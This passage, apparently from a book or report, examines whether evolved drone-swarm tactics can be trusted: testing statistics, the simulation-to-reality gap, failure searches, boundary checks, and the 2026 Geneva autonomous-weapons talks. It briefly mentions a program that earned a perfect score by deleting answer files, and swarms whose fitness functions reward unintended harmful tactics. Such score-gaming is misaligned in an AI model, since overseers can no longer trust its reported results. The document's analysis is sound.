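For the most dangerous systems, the usual statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing, as Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Showing that a system meets a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is common in civil aviation, would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Few people would hold a drone guarding a fuel depot to that target, since the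 acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure can do.

A clean record also covers only the failures that testers looked for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of medical treatments, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a trial reports none. If the simulator records whether the depot survived but not whether a drone strayed into the civilian air corridor, 30,000 clean raids are no evidence that the drones stayed out of the corridor.

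### An enemy chooses the conditions

The bound holds only for raids drawn the same way as the test raids. Even if the designers randomise every condition they can think of, an enemy can choose the ones in which the swarm does worst.

Suppose one random raid in 20,000 begins with a particular feint, and the swarm loses every raid that begins this way. A test of 30,000 random raids has about a 22% chance of never including the feint. Even if the feint does appear, a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 looks excellent. But an enemy who discovers the feint will use it every time, and the failure rate will then be 100%.

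Storms and worn bearings don't become more common because the drones handle them badly, so past weather and wear are a fair guide to future conditions. An opponent, however, has every reason to create conditions unlike those in the tests. Testing against many evolved opponents helps, but the real enemy may not resemble any of them.

Knowing how a swarm works lets people predict what it may do in conditions they haven't tested. For example, the depot ring closes because each drone moves away from its neighbours, whose positions it learns by radio. Somebody who knows this can predict that jamming the radios may leave a gap, which no number of raids with working radios would reveal. Thompson and Layzell's confidence in their evolved circuit came from this kind of reasoning, not from years of trials.

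### The reality gap

Nearly all trials of evolved tactics take place in simulation, so the bound applies to the simulated swarm. The reality gap is the loss of performance when a policy made in simulation runs on real machines.

Every simulator is wrong somewhere, and evolution can turn a small error into a large one. If a simulator lets drones brake slightly better than real ones can, policies that fly fast and stop at the last moment will reach intruders sooner and score higher, while policies that leave a sensible margin will die out. After 100 generations, the whole population may depend on braking that real drones can't achieve.

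Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, measured the gap for swarms of 20 e-pucks, the small wheeled robots used in the earlier Brussels experiments. They tested nine versions of neuroevolution, from the simple EvoStick to some of the most advanced methods available. The five missions included gathering in a shelter, carrying imaginary food to a nest and passing through a gate in the right direction. Each method produced ten controllers per mission, using 200,000 simulated runs per controller, for a total of 450 evolved neural networks and about 90 million runs.

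The networks did well in simulation, but all nine methods performed much worse on the real robots, and the differences between them disappeared. At best they did only slightly better than RandomWalk, a control program in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns by a random amount and drives on.

RandomWalk performed about equally well in simulation and reality, so the simulator cannot have been wildly inaccurate. But unlike the networks, RandomWalk had not been optimised in that simulator. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the networks had overfitted, meaning they had adapted to details of the simulation that do not hold elsewhere.

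The researchers could identify some of the differences between the simulation and the real robots. Simulated robots slid along the walls and past one another, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. Simulated robots were also identical, and some networks made them circle in an orderly way. The real robots differed slightly in their sensors and motors, and some of their circles were squashed.

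Chocolate, the method that assembles ready-made modules, used the same simulator and the same number of runs. Its performance dropped much less on the real robots, where it did significantly better than every neuroevolution method. Hasselmann and colleagues attribute this to its small range of possible designs. Chocolate can combine only six behaviours and six conditions, so it has few ways to exploit the simulator's errors. Even EvoStick's simple network has 50 weights that evolution can set freely.

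### How badly a simulator can mislead

Two of the same researchers then asked how well simulation predicts real performance in general. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, collected 1,021 controllers for 45 missions from seven earlier studies, all designed in one simulator and tested on real e-pucks. They measured the error of each prediction as

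error = ((predicted score − real score) / real score)²

The error is the gap between the simulated and real scores, divided by the real score and then squared, so a controller that scores 60 in simulation and 10 on the robots has an error of 25. The median error was almost 26 for controllers made by neuroevolution, which means a typical network scored about six times as high in simulation as in reality. The median was 0.1 for controllers built from modules and 0.08 for those designed by people. For both of these groups, the simulated score was typically off by about 30%.

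Ligot and Birattari also compared controllers in pairs. The simulator used for the design identified the better controller in only 47% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Many pairs were hard to separate because their real performance was close, but this is still a poor result for the simulator that had selected the controllers.

Testing in a second simulator with different settings gave better predictions. The median error for neuroevolution fell from almost 26 to 1, but this test identified the better controller only 54% of the time. A designer could use a second simulator to catch a controller that depends on the first simulator's quirks, but should not rely on it to choose between two good controllers.

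None of these robots flew or faced an enemy. A drone can differ from its simulation in more ways than a slow wheeled robot can, so there is little reason to expect a smaller gap between simulation and reality in combat. Newer methods have not removed this gap. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, a 2026 study of swarms that learned from demonstrations, found that most behaviours were still recognisable on real robots, but that the effect of the move on performance varied by mission. In one mission, the real robots did better than the simulated ones.

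Evolving the policy on real drones, the obvious solution, would be dangerous. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) explains that evolution tries random changes, and many of these would cause collisions in a flying swarm.

### Thirty drones that did cross the gap

Evolved settings can work in real flight. In *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018) used them to fly 30 quadcopters as a flock with no central control. The drones kept apart, matched their neighbours' velocities and turned back at the virtual walls of an arena more than 200 metres across.

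People wrote the flocking rules, and an evolutionary search set 11 numbers in them, such as the distance at which drones begin to repel one another. The search used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws candidate settings from a probability distribution and reshapes the distribution around the better ones. Each run scored 15,000 candidates, each in a ten-minute simulation of 100 drones with sensor noise and a one-second delay in every message.

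Vásárhelyi and colleagues used a fitness function that multiplied six scores between 0 and 1, for aims such as avoiding collisions and flying at the right speed, so a flock could not make up for a terrible result on one aim by doing well on the others. At 4 metres per second, the best candidate scored 0.92. When they ran its settings another 100 times, the average was only 0.81, and a few drones occasionally collided.

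The researchers had an explanation for the collisions. The collision penalty had to rise gradually to guide the search, so a few collisions lowered the score only slightly, while a tightly packed flock gained points for staying connected and coordinated. Because each setting had a plain meaning, they could correct for this by hand. Before the real flights, they strengthened the repulsion between drones and changed several other settings, accepting a sparser and more sluggish flock.

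The real drones flew for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, at 4 to 8 metres per second, without colliding with one another or with the virtual obstacles. The closest pairs stayed about 5 to 15 metres apart, although the satellite positioning could be wrong by 2 or 3 metres.

CMA-ES was among the methods that failed on the e-pucks, so the search algorithm alone cannot explain the success. A small, readable rule, a simulator with realistic delays and a cautious human adjustment probably all helped, but the study doesn't separate their effects. Flocking without an opponent is also easier than fighting. Test flights are a slow way to gather evidence of safety, since even 100 flights without a collision would not rule out a collision rate of 3% per flight.

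### Making the simulation less predictable

Designers often guard against the reality gap by varying the simulator on purpose. Before each depot raid, the program might draw new values for every drone's motor strength, the camera range, the message delay and the wind. During the raid, it adds random errors to the sensor readings, and it scores each genome by its average over many such raids. A policy that needs perfect brakes will do badly in most of them, and selection will remove it.

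Adding noise to the simulation is not enough by itself. All the neuroevolution methods that Hasselmann and colleagues tested used noisy simulation and random starting positions, and they still failed. Random variation protects only against errors in the features a designer thinks to vary. If nobody varies the friction between a robot and a wall, the evolved behavior can still depend on the simulated friction.

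Bossens and Tarapore (2020), in *QED*, went further and evolved a separate controller for each of many environments. They varied six things, including the number of robots, their speed, the range of their sensors and the number of obstacles. Each had four settings, which gives 4⁶, or 4,096, possible environments. The program keeps an archive with room for one controller per environment.

The search begins with 2,000 random neural networks. It tests each one in a randomly chosen environment and stores it in the place for that environment if the place is empty or holds a worse network. It then repeatedly picks a stored network at random, mutates a copy, tests the copy in another random environment, and keeps it if it beats the network stored there. A network that evolved in a crowded arena can therefore have descendants that do well in an empty one.

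Bossens and Tarapore then damaged the simulated swarm. They gave each of the ten robots either a random fault, such as a half-speed wheel or a blinded front sensor, or no fault. The swarm typically lost 23% of its performance when it kept the network that had been best for healthy robots, but only 8% when it switched to the best network in the archive for those particular faults. Under some of the replacement networks, robots with broken front sensors patrolled in reverse and used their rear sensors instead.

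Three other ways of building a varied archive also worked, though their typical losses after recovery were somewhat higher, at up to 12%. QED's variety had a drawback, because its best networks did worse than the other methods' in a task where healthy robots had to spread out. None of the methods restored flocking, because all the robots ran copies of the same network, and a robot with a weak left wheel needs a different correction from one with a weak right wheel.

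The experiment also left out the time a swarm would need to find the best replacement network. Real drones might have to try several, and in a raid the depot could be lost while they did so. The archive covers sensor ranges and obstacles, but not new enemy tactics.

### Searching for failures

A designer can use a second evolutionary search to look for failures in the finished swarm, rather than wait for them to turn up by chance. The swarm's policy stays fixed, and each genome describes a scenario: where the intruders start, when they move, how strong the wind is, and which drone loses its camera.

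The fitness function gives a test scenario a higher score the closer the swarm comes to failing. It might measure how close an intruder gets to the depot, or how close two drones come to colliding. The program breeds new scenarios from the worst near misses until some of them produce failures. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) describes a search of this kind for self-driving cars. The search starts with random scenarios, breeds them to produce as many conflicts between vehicles as possible, and then mutates the most promising one to look for crashes. When the scenarios become too similar, it starts again from new random ones.

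This method has an advantage over random testing because it can learn from near misses. If the swarm fails in one scenario in 100,000, then 30,000 random trials have only about a 26% chance of finding the failure. A search that moves toward closer and closer near misses may find it much sooner. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), a genetic algorithm found twice as many failures in driving software as random testing did with the same budget. A failure with no near misses around it would be as hard to find as it is with random testing.

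Automated searches have also found failures that arise from how drones in a swarm react to one another. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) searched simulated swarms for cases in which giving one drone a false satellite position made another crash, because the others react to where they believe the first drone is. Their tools, which were not evolutionary, had average success rates of 49% to 87%, except that one tool found no such cases for one of the two control algorithms. The drone with the false position was not in the collision, so an investigator who examined only the crashed drone might miss the cause.

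People still have to check a search's results. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), a search of a control system for small drones flagged 11 possible faults. After reviewing the logs with the system's lead architect, the researchers judged three to be false alarms.

A failure search cannot measure how often a swarm fails, because it deliberately picks unusual scenarios. If it finds no failures, the swarm may still be unsafe, since the search may have been weak or its scenarios may have left something out. But a failure search comes closer than the other methods to what an enemy would do, so finding no failures in a long search is better evidence that the swarm can withstand an adaptive opponent than finding none in the same number of random raids.

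### Limits outside the evolved policy

A designer can also put fixed limits around a policy without understanding it. A separate program on each drone checks the policy's commands against a rule and blocks or replaces any that would break it. A geographic limit keeps the drone inside a boundary, and another rule might stop it from ramming anything outside a set zone.

A boundary has to act before the drone reaches it. If the drone flies at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and brakes at a rate *a*, it needs

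stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A drone flying at 20 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking of 5 metres per second squared, needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. The check must take over at least that far from the boundary, plus a margin for wind and position errors. If those figures are right, the drone will stay inside the boundary no matter what the evolved policy commands. This assurance is much stronger than a clean test record because it doesn't depend on which situations the designer tested.

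A boundary check depends on an accurate position for the drone. If the satellite position is false, the drone can cross the boundary without the check detecting it. A check on targets likewise depends on the sensors that identify them.

Limits on single vehicles also don't prevent failures of the group. Suppose each depot drone may chase an intruder up to 200 metres from the depot. All five can obey the rule and still leave together, with none left to stop a second intruder. Boundaries can also create a new hazard. Vásárhelyi and colleagues warn that when a very large flock meets a wall, the drones at the front come under pressure from those behind, as people do in a crowd, and may end up dangerously close together.

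A rule for the group, such as "at least three drones must stay", is harder to enforce because no drone can check it alone. Suppose one of five drones is already away, and two others detect an intruder at the same moment. If each is still tracking the other four as present, both will leave and only two will remain. Radio delays make such mistakes more likely, and jamming makes them worse.

Designers can get around this by turning the group rule into individual ones before the mission. If drones 1, 2 and 3 may never leave the depot, each can check its own rule without a radio, and at least three will stay as long as all three are working. The swarm loses some flexibility, because the drone nearest to an intruder may be one of those forbidden to chase it. Many group harms can't be translated into individual rules this simply. For example, no list of individual rules obviously prevents a feint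 from luring the swarm into a bad position.

### Proof instead of trials

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program has some property for every possible input, not just the tested ones. It works better on fuzzy rules, like those in the air-combat program ALPHA, than on large neural networks, because the rules are few and have a known structure.

In the invented pair of rules, one sets an aircraft's defensiveness at 90% for a close enemy and the other sets it at 10% for a far one. The program takes a weighted average of the two values, which cannot lie outside them, so defensiveness always stays between 10% and 90%, whatever the distance. This is a complete proof, and it would hold even if evolution had chosen the numbers and nobody knew why.

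But the proof does not establish that a defensiveness of 90% keeps the aircraft alive. That depends on missiles, physics and the enemy, and a proof about them is reliable only if the equations describing them are accurate. Properties of a whole swarm are also far harder to prove than properties of one drone's rules, even though proof software need not check every combination of readings one at a time. Five drones with 625 possible sets of readings each have 625⁵ combinations between them, or about 95 trillion, before counting how the readings change as the drones move.

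### Swarm against swarm in the air

On 9 February 2017, the Georgia Tech Research Institute and the Naval Postgraduate School each flew a swarm of small aircraft in a mock battle over Camp Roberts in California. The institute's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* (2017) describes it as perhaps the first live encounter of its kind. Each side launched ten foam-winged aircraft, but two on one side had technical problems, so the battle was ten against eight. A ground computer decided when one aircraft could have attacked another.

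During the experiment, the autopilots enforced airspace boundaries, and a safety pilot stood ready to take over any aircraft. Conditions were also favorable because satellite tracking gave every aircraft the positions of all the others. Georgia Tech was using machine learning to improve its system but does not mention evolved tactics in its account.

The teams flew three sorties. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but by an exact calculation, three sorties without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Georgia Tech's first-stage simulator ran 30 times faster than real time, so one computer could simulate 30,000 half-hour battles in about three weeks. Flying them nonstop would take 15,000 hours, or more than a year and a half.

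A larger contest followed at the same site in April 2017. According to Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge*, teams from three US military academies fought with up to 25 aircraft a side in 30-minute rounds. They prepared with a simulator that its developers could run millions of times. A battle with 50 aircraft gives plenty of evidence about engines and radios, but it is still only one trial of how one team's tactic fares against another's.

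Live flights are still useful because they can show what a simulator leaves out. In April, the team that launched first had an advantage, and the number of aircraft strained the wireless network. A simulation that starts with every drone airborne and in perfect contact would miss both effects. Schuety and Will's simulation included launching, and their evolved attackers exploited it by striking early.

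## The dispute over trusting evolved swarms in combat

The drone swarms known to have been used in combat are much simpler than those researchers evolve in simulation. In most documented cases, a person picks the targets and the software decides which drone attacks which target.

The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article first published in The Economist, describes several of these systems. With Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, drones fly themselves to a chosen area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them which targets to strike. Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, reportedly had its first success in September 2025 with one scout and two bombers. The operator uses the scout to find a target, and the bombers then attack it automatically. Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion,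 may also be in use in Ukraine. It sends drones at targets in order of priority and gives a lost drone's target to another drone.

Russian V2U attack drones use a simple queue to divide up targets. Each drone has wings of a different colour, so a red one might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and take its followers with it, so one blocked view can disrupt the whole group.

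None of these systems needs evolved tactics, and the article doesn't mention any. This is only weak evidence that nobody has fielded such tactics, because armies rarely publish their software and a video of an attack doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the settings.

Some Chinese research is closer to the experiments with evolved swarms. *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, a January 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes a simulation at Beihang University in which five defending drones fought five attackers. The defenders singled out the most vulnerable enemy, as hawks do, and the attackers dodged like doves. The defenders destroyed all five attackers in 5.3 seconds.

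According to the report, the engineers "trained" the defenders, which could mean reinforcement learning, evolution or writing a rule based on what hawks do. The report also mentions algorithms based on ants, sheep, coyotes and whales. Some algorithms with animal names are search methods, like particle swarm optimisation, so part of this research may resemble evolution more than the talk of animals suggests. The report gives too little detail to tell.

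Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told the Journal that the Beihang work was a fairly minor advance, although it modelled flight more realistically than similar studies. He thinks the bigger obstacle is getting such algorithms to work on real drones, which cannot yet perceive one another well and rely on radio links that an enemy can disrupt. Many of the evolved tactics have this problem. For example, the defenders that Douglas and colleagues evolved always knew exactly where every other drone was.

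### Marks and the case for accepting surprises

Robert Marks, who helped evolve the self-sacrificing dweebs and the rival gangs, argues in *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020) that the United States must develop autonomous weapons because its adversaries will. His best argument for letting swarms act on their own is speed. When two swarms fight, each drone may have to react within milliseconds, and no person can do that for one drone, let alone hundreds. Jamming can also cut the link to a human operator when the operator is most needed.

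He still wants human supervision wherever possible. For example, a person might switch a swarm from defence to attack and leave the individual manoeuvres to the drones.

Marks accepts that such weapons will sometimes do things their programmers did not expect. His example is German torpedoes in the Second World War that homed in on engine noise and could turn round and sink the submarine that had fired them. Crews began switching off their engines after firing, and engineers later changed the torpedo so that it began tracking sound only when it was far enough away. These fixes dealt with that problem, but Marks warns that there may always be another that nobody expected.

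He also argues that a small increase in complexity can greatly increase the number of situations to test. If a weapon's response depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. With 20 conditions, there are more than a million. He recommends giving weapons narrow missions and keeping those missions separate, so that a person chooses one at a time, as operators of the US Navy's Aegis system do. Two separate missions with ten conditions each have only 2,048 combinations in total. This is good advice for evolved swarms too, but it helps them less because the drones also react to one another.

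Marks compares autonomous weapons to self-driving cars, which he thinks people might reasonably adopt once they kill significantly fewer people than human drivers do. This standard is measurable for cars, which can be tested on plenty of roads. It is hard to apply to weapons because, as Marks explains, there are few wars to test them in, and an enemy will look for the situation that the designers missed.

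In Mind Matters News' *Marks: We Can't Do Without Autonomous Killer Robots in Combat* (2021), Marks proposes a different test, which is whether a weapon will do what it was designed to do "and no more". It is not clear how to apply this to an evolved swarm. If the test refers to tactics, his own dweebs failed it, because nobody designed their decoys. If it refers to the score, they passed because the decoys raised it, but the program that got a perfect score by deleting the answer files also passed.

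### Klare and the case for alarm

Klare (2024), in *The Killer Robots Are Here. It’s Time to Be Worried*, starts from the same fact, that swarms produce behaviour nobody programmed, but draws the opposite conclusion. He imagines a swarm ordered to destroy all the enemy radars and anti-aircraft missiles in an area, without being told how. The drones might choose a tactic that no human commander would have, such as attacking a communications centre that the enemy also uses to control its nuclear weapons.

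A fitness function could produce this kind of mistake without any drone reasoning about strategy. If the simulation rewards a swarm whenever a radar stops transmitting, evolution might favor destroying a power station that supplies four radars. If the station also supplies a hospital that the simulation leaves out, the score will not reflect the harm.

Klare is less convincing when he suggests that a swarm's "group-mind" might override its instructions to return to base, or turn on friendly forces as the machines do in the *Terminator* films. In most experiments on evolved combat, the policy stops changing once evolution ends. Such a policy can still behave badly in new conditions, but it cannot rewrite its orders, and a separate boundary check could still restrain it. The worry applies better to swarms that keep learning during a mission. The frisbee-pushing robots kept learning while they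 worked, so this is possible, at least in a table-sized arena.

His strongest point concerns what happens when two sides' machines meet. He cites the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 recommended the rapid military use of AI but also warned of unintended escalation, partly because of "untested complexities of interaction" between AI weapons. Each side can test its swarm against opponents it has bred or guessed at, but not against the other's real swarm before a crisis. An evolved defence might respond to a warning manoeuvre as if it were the start of an attack. If Marks is right that people are too slow to direct such a fight, they may also be too slow to stop it.

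Klare complained in 2024 that diplomats had not considered emergent behaviour. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), does at least name swarms as a concern. It notes that armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and often under human supervision, but warns that swarm technology and the use of AI in targeting could erode these limits.

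### Relying on a record and understanding a system

In a 2018 article on autonomous weapons, Heather Roff and David Danks distinguished two kinds of trust. The first depends only on a record of reliable, predictable behaviour, and people can trust a rifle or a lift in this way. The second, such as trust in a fellow soldier, depends on understanding the trusted party's values, beliefs and tendencies. They argue that a truly autonomous weapon won't be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war for soldiers to trust it on its record alone. Soldiers would therefore need the second kind of trust, but the way armed forces buy weapons and train with them gives soldiers little chance to develop it.

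The comparison with a fellow soldier fits an evolved swarm poorly, because a policy made of 18 curve heights has no values or beliefs to understand. But evolved policies do have tendencies, such as the rabbits' habit of running toward foxes. People can discover these by experiment, even when they could not see them in a record of success.

In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) similarly treats predictability and understandability as separate properties of military AI. Among the evolved systems, Thompson's circuit was predictable in its usual conditions but not fully understood. The blue gang's graphs were readable, but its orbiting attack was hard to predict from them. A rule requiring only one of these properties would allow a system that lacked the other.

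### What a commander must foresee

The laws of war require a commander to judge what an attack will do, but not to understand a weapon's electronics. As the ICRC explains, the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to any use of force, including force that involves AI.

Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and it rules out attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Precautions include checking the target, choosing means that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

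A tested but unexplained tactic can meet these demands when the mission limits what the tactic can do. Suppose the depot drones can strike only other drones, over a fenced area with no civilians. The commander doesn't need to know whether they will attack in a ring, a pincer or a clump, because the likely effects on civilians are the same in each case. Engineers know how to study the remaining risks, such as falling wreckage or a failed position check.

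The choice of tactic matters much more near a village. Suppose an evolved swarm attacks an enemy headquarters in 1,000 simulated battles. In 50 of them, decoys approach over the village, and the ones that the defenders shoot down fall on houses and kill an average of four people. The average over all the battles is

50 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.2 deaths per attack

Suppose the decoys take that route whenever the defenders have guns east of the village, as they do today. The figure for this attack is then four, but a commander who has only the 0.2 figure might reasonably think the risk is small.

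Testers could discover the pattern by sorting the 1,000 battles by where the guns were, but only if they first suspected that the guns mattered. Someone who understood why the decoys flew over the village would also know what to look for in the next village. The best legal argument for explanation is that proportionality is a judgement about a particular attack, while a test record gives an average over many attacks that may be unlike it.

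Precautions are a further problem because a commander can call off an attack only after noticing that something has gone wrong. If a swarm suddenly splits in two, half of it may be lost, or it may be starting a pincer attack. An operator who doesn't know what the tactic normally looks like could call off a lawful attack or let an unlawful one continue. Watching many simulated attacks would help operators recognise the tactic, even if nobody could explain the policy. If the fight lasts only a few seconds, the operator may have no time to call off the attack, so the judgement has to come before launch.

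### Who answers for a tactic nobody designed

Marks places responsibility with the programmer and the user. He calls an unexpected result an accident if it does not come from carelessness or stupidity. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which wants binding limits on autonomous weapons, also rejects blaming the machine. But its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

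Several people's choices contributed to the harm in the power station case. One person wrote a score that counted a silent radar as a success. Another left the hospital out of the simulation. A testing team approved the swarm without checking how it silenced the radars, and a commander launched it. None of them chose to attack the power station, and each could blame someone else involved.

This is harder to resolve because a commander's legal responsibility depends largely on what the commander knew or should have expected. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If nobody foresaw the attack on the power station, a prosecutor might be unable to prove that any one person committed a crime. The state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, but it too could argue that the harm was unforeseeable when the attack began.

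Taken too far, that defence would reward ignorance, because the people who had studied their swarm least could claim to be the most surprised. It is better to ask whether they had adequate grounds for launching it. A commander who could not say what the swarm might attack was already at fault before it reached the power station. This puts the burden on testing and approval, the stages at which most of the relevant decisions are made.

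States disagree about whether existing law covers such cases. Russia and the United States argue that it does, while other states want new rules to close possible gaps in accountability, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

A program can save every genome, score and random number from an evolutionary run, which is an advantage over relying on a commander's memory. Investigators could replay the run, find the generation in which the swarm began attacking power stations, and see how the score rewarded those attacks. The record would show which human choices let the tactic succeed, even if it didn't explain how the final policy works.

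### The American directive and the September 2026 text

The main US policy on these weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. After three years of talks, the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a text overnight on 4–5 September 2026. The text is not binding, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

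| | Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Weapons must work as anticipated in realistic conditions | No direct reference; people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects |
| Testing | Realistic tests, including against opponents that adapt | Measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life |
| Human judgement | "Appropriate levels" over the use of force | Control and human judgement as needed to comply with the law |

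The directive's testing rule is demanding for an evolved swarm. Tests against co-evolved opponents and searches for failures come closer to what it describes than random battles against a scripted enemy, which would hardly satisfy it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended; if it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Any change to the system after the initial operational tests requires further checks, so a team that bred a new genome for the same drones would need to check it before using it.

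The directive applies the department's AI principles, under which the relevant staff should understand the technology and be able to audit how it was made, but it does not require an explanation of each tactic. A complete record of an evolutionary run might satisfy the auditors without showing why the tactic works.

Negotiators in Geneva were divided over explainability, among other issues. An earlier draft would have required states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected in January that the clause had disappeared. The July 2026 draft included similar requirements, which ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to preserve. That draft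 also called for testing in realistic and variable conditions, and would have banned the use of weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch blames this weakening on certain states, including Russia and the United States. The wording also posed a more practical problem, because "adequately predictable" could mean a failure rate below 3% or one below 1 in 10,000, which are very different standards. In one United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate notes that several countries kept asking how predictable and reliable a weapon would have to be.

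The text still requires understanding, but in a weaker form. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explains a change to the draft of 3 September. He said it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon, so the new wording required only that they be able to understand it. His later summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, still includes a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

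A designer could argue that an evolved swarm meets this requirement if simulations show what it does, even if nobody can explain its neural network. A critic could reply that nobody can understand the effects "in different circumstances" without knowing what causes them. The summary supports either reading, and the village example shows why the choice matters.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said shortly before the text's adoption that its description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers meant it to do. That criterion suits evolved systems, whose abilities may go beyond what anyone intended. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have picked, such as a particular enemy formation, and a whole class of targets from which the system picks for itself. A swarm that can attack only the group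 its operator has picked would probably fall outside the description, even if it had evolved its method of attack and nobody could explain it, because the description mainly concerns who chooses the target.

The term "human judgement" is also open to interpretation. Türkiye joined the agreement on the understanding that its references to human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control. Russia accepts the need for human control but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

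The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not turn the text into a treaty. States agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

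### Four uses with different risks

How far to trust evolved tactics depends on how they are used. The safest use is to offer them to human planners as suggestions. A planner who sees Ilachinski's pincer in a simulation can ask why it worked, notice that the bred force also had longer-range weapons, and either adapt the idea or drop it. The planner then issues orders that people can question before anyone acts on them. A misleading simulation could still lead to a bad plan, but planners already have to guard against that.

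Steering unarmed drones is riskier, because the evolved policy acts directly on the world. A search swarm could collide with an aircraft or miss a casualty. But designers can describe most of the harms in advance, test for them and set fixed limits on speed and position. The 30 drones that flew with evolved settings show how this can work when the rules are readable and people adjust them cautiously before flight.

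Defence against drones and missiles is the strongest case for an armed swarm. The attack may be too fast for people to handle, the targets are machines, and defenders of a fixed site such as a depot know which area to clear of civilians. Under the American directive, some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against such attacks do not have to go through its special senior approval process. The ICRC would also allow autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, provided that other safeguards are in place. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day, which is a lawful target while it does so but may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it.

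Even a defensive swarm needs limits. If its fitness function rewards only interceptions, it may learn to chase attackers over a town, where the wreckage will fall on people. A good record over open desert doesn't show whether a swarm will do this.

Choosing human targets is the hardest use to justify. A lawful attack can become unlawful within seconds if the target surrenders, is wounded or turns out to be a civilian. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Evolving a swarm's tactics in simulation adds to that risk if nobody in the simulation can surrender.

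Supporters could reply that soldiers also kill people who are surrendering, out of fear, anger or confusion, and that a machine might do so less often. That is possible, but showing it would take evidence of how well a swarm recognises surrender, which a record of winning simulated battles does not provide. The ICRC asked states in August 2026 to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people to the Geneva text, and it was still calling for one after the review conference in November.
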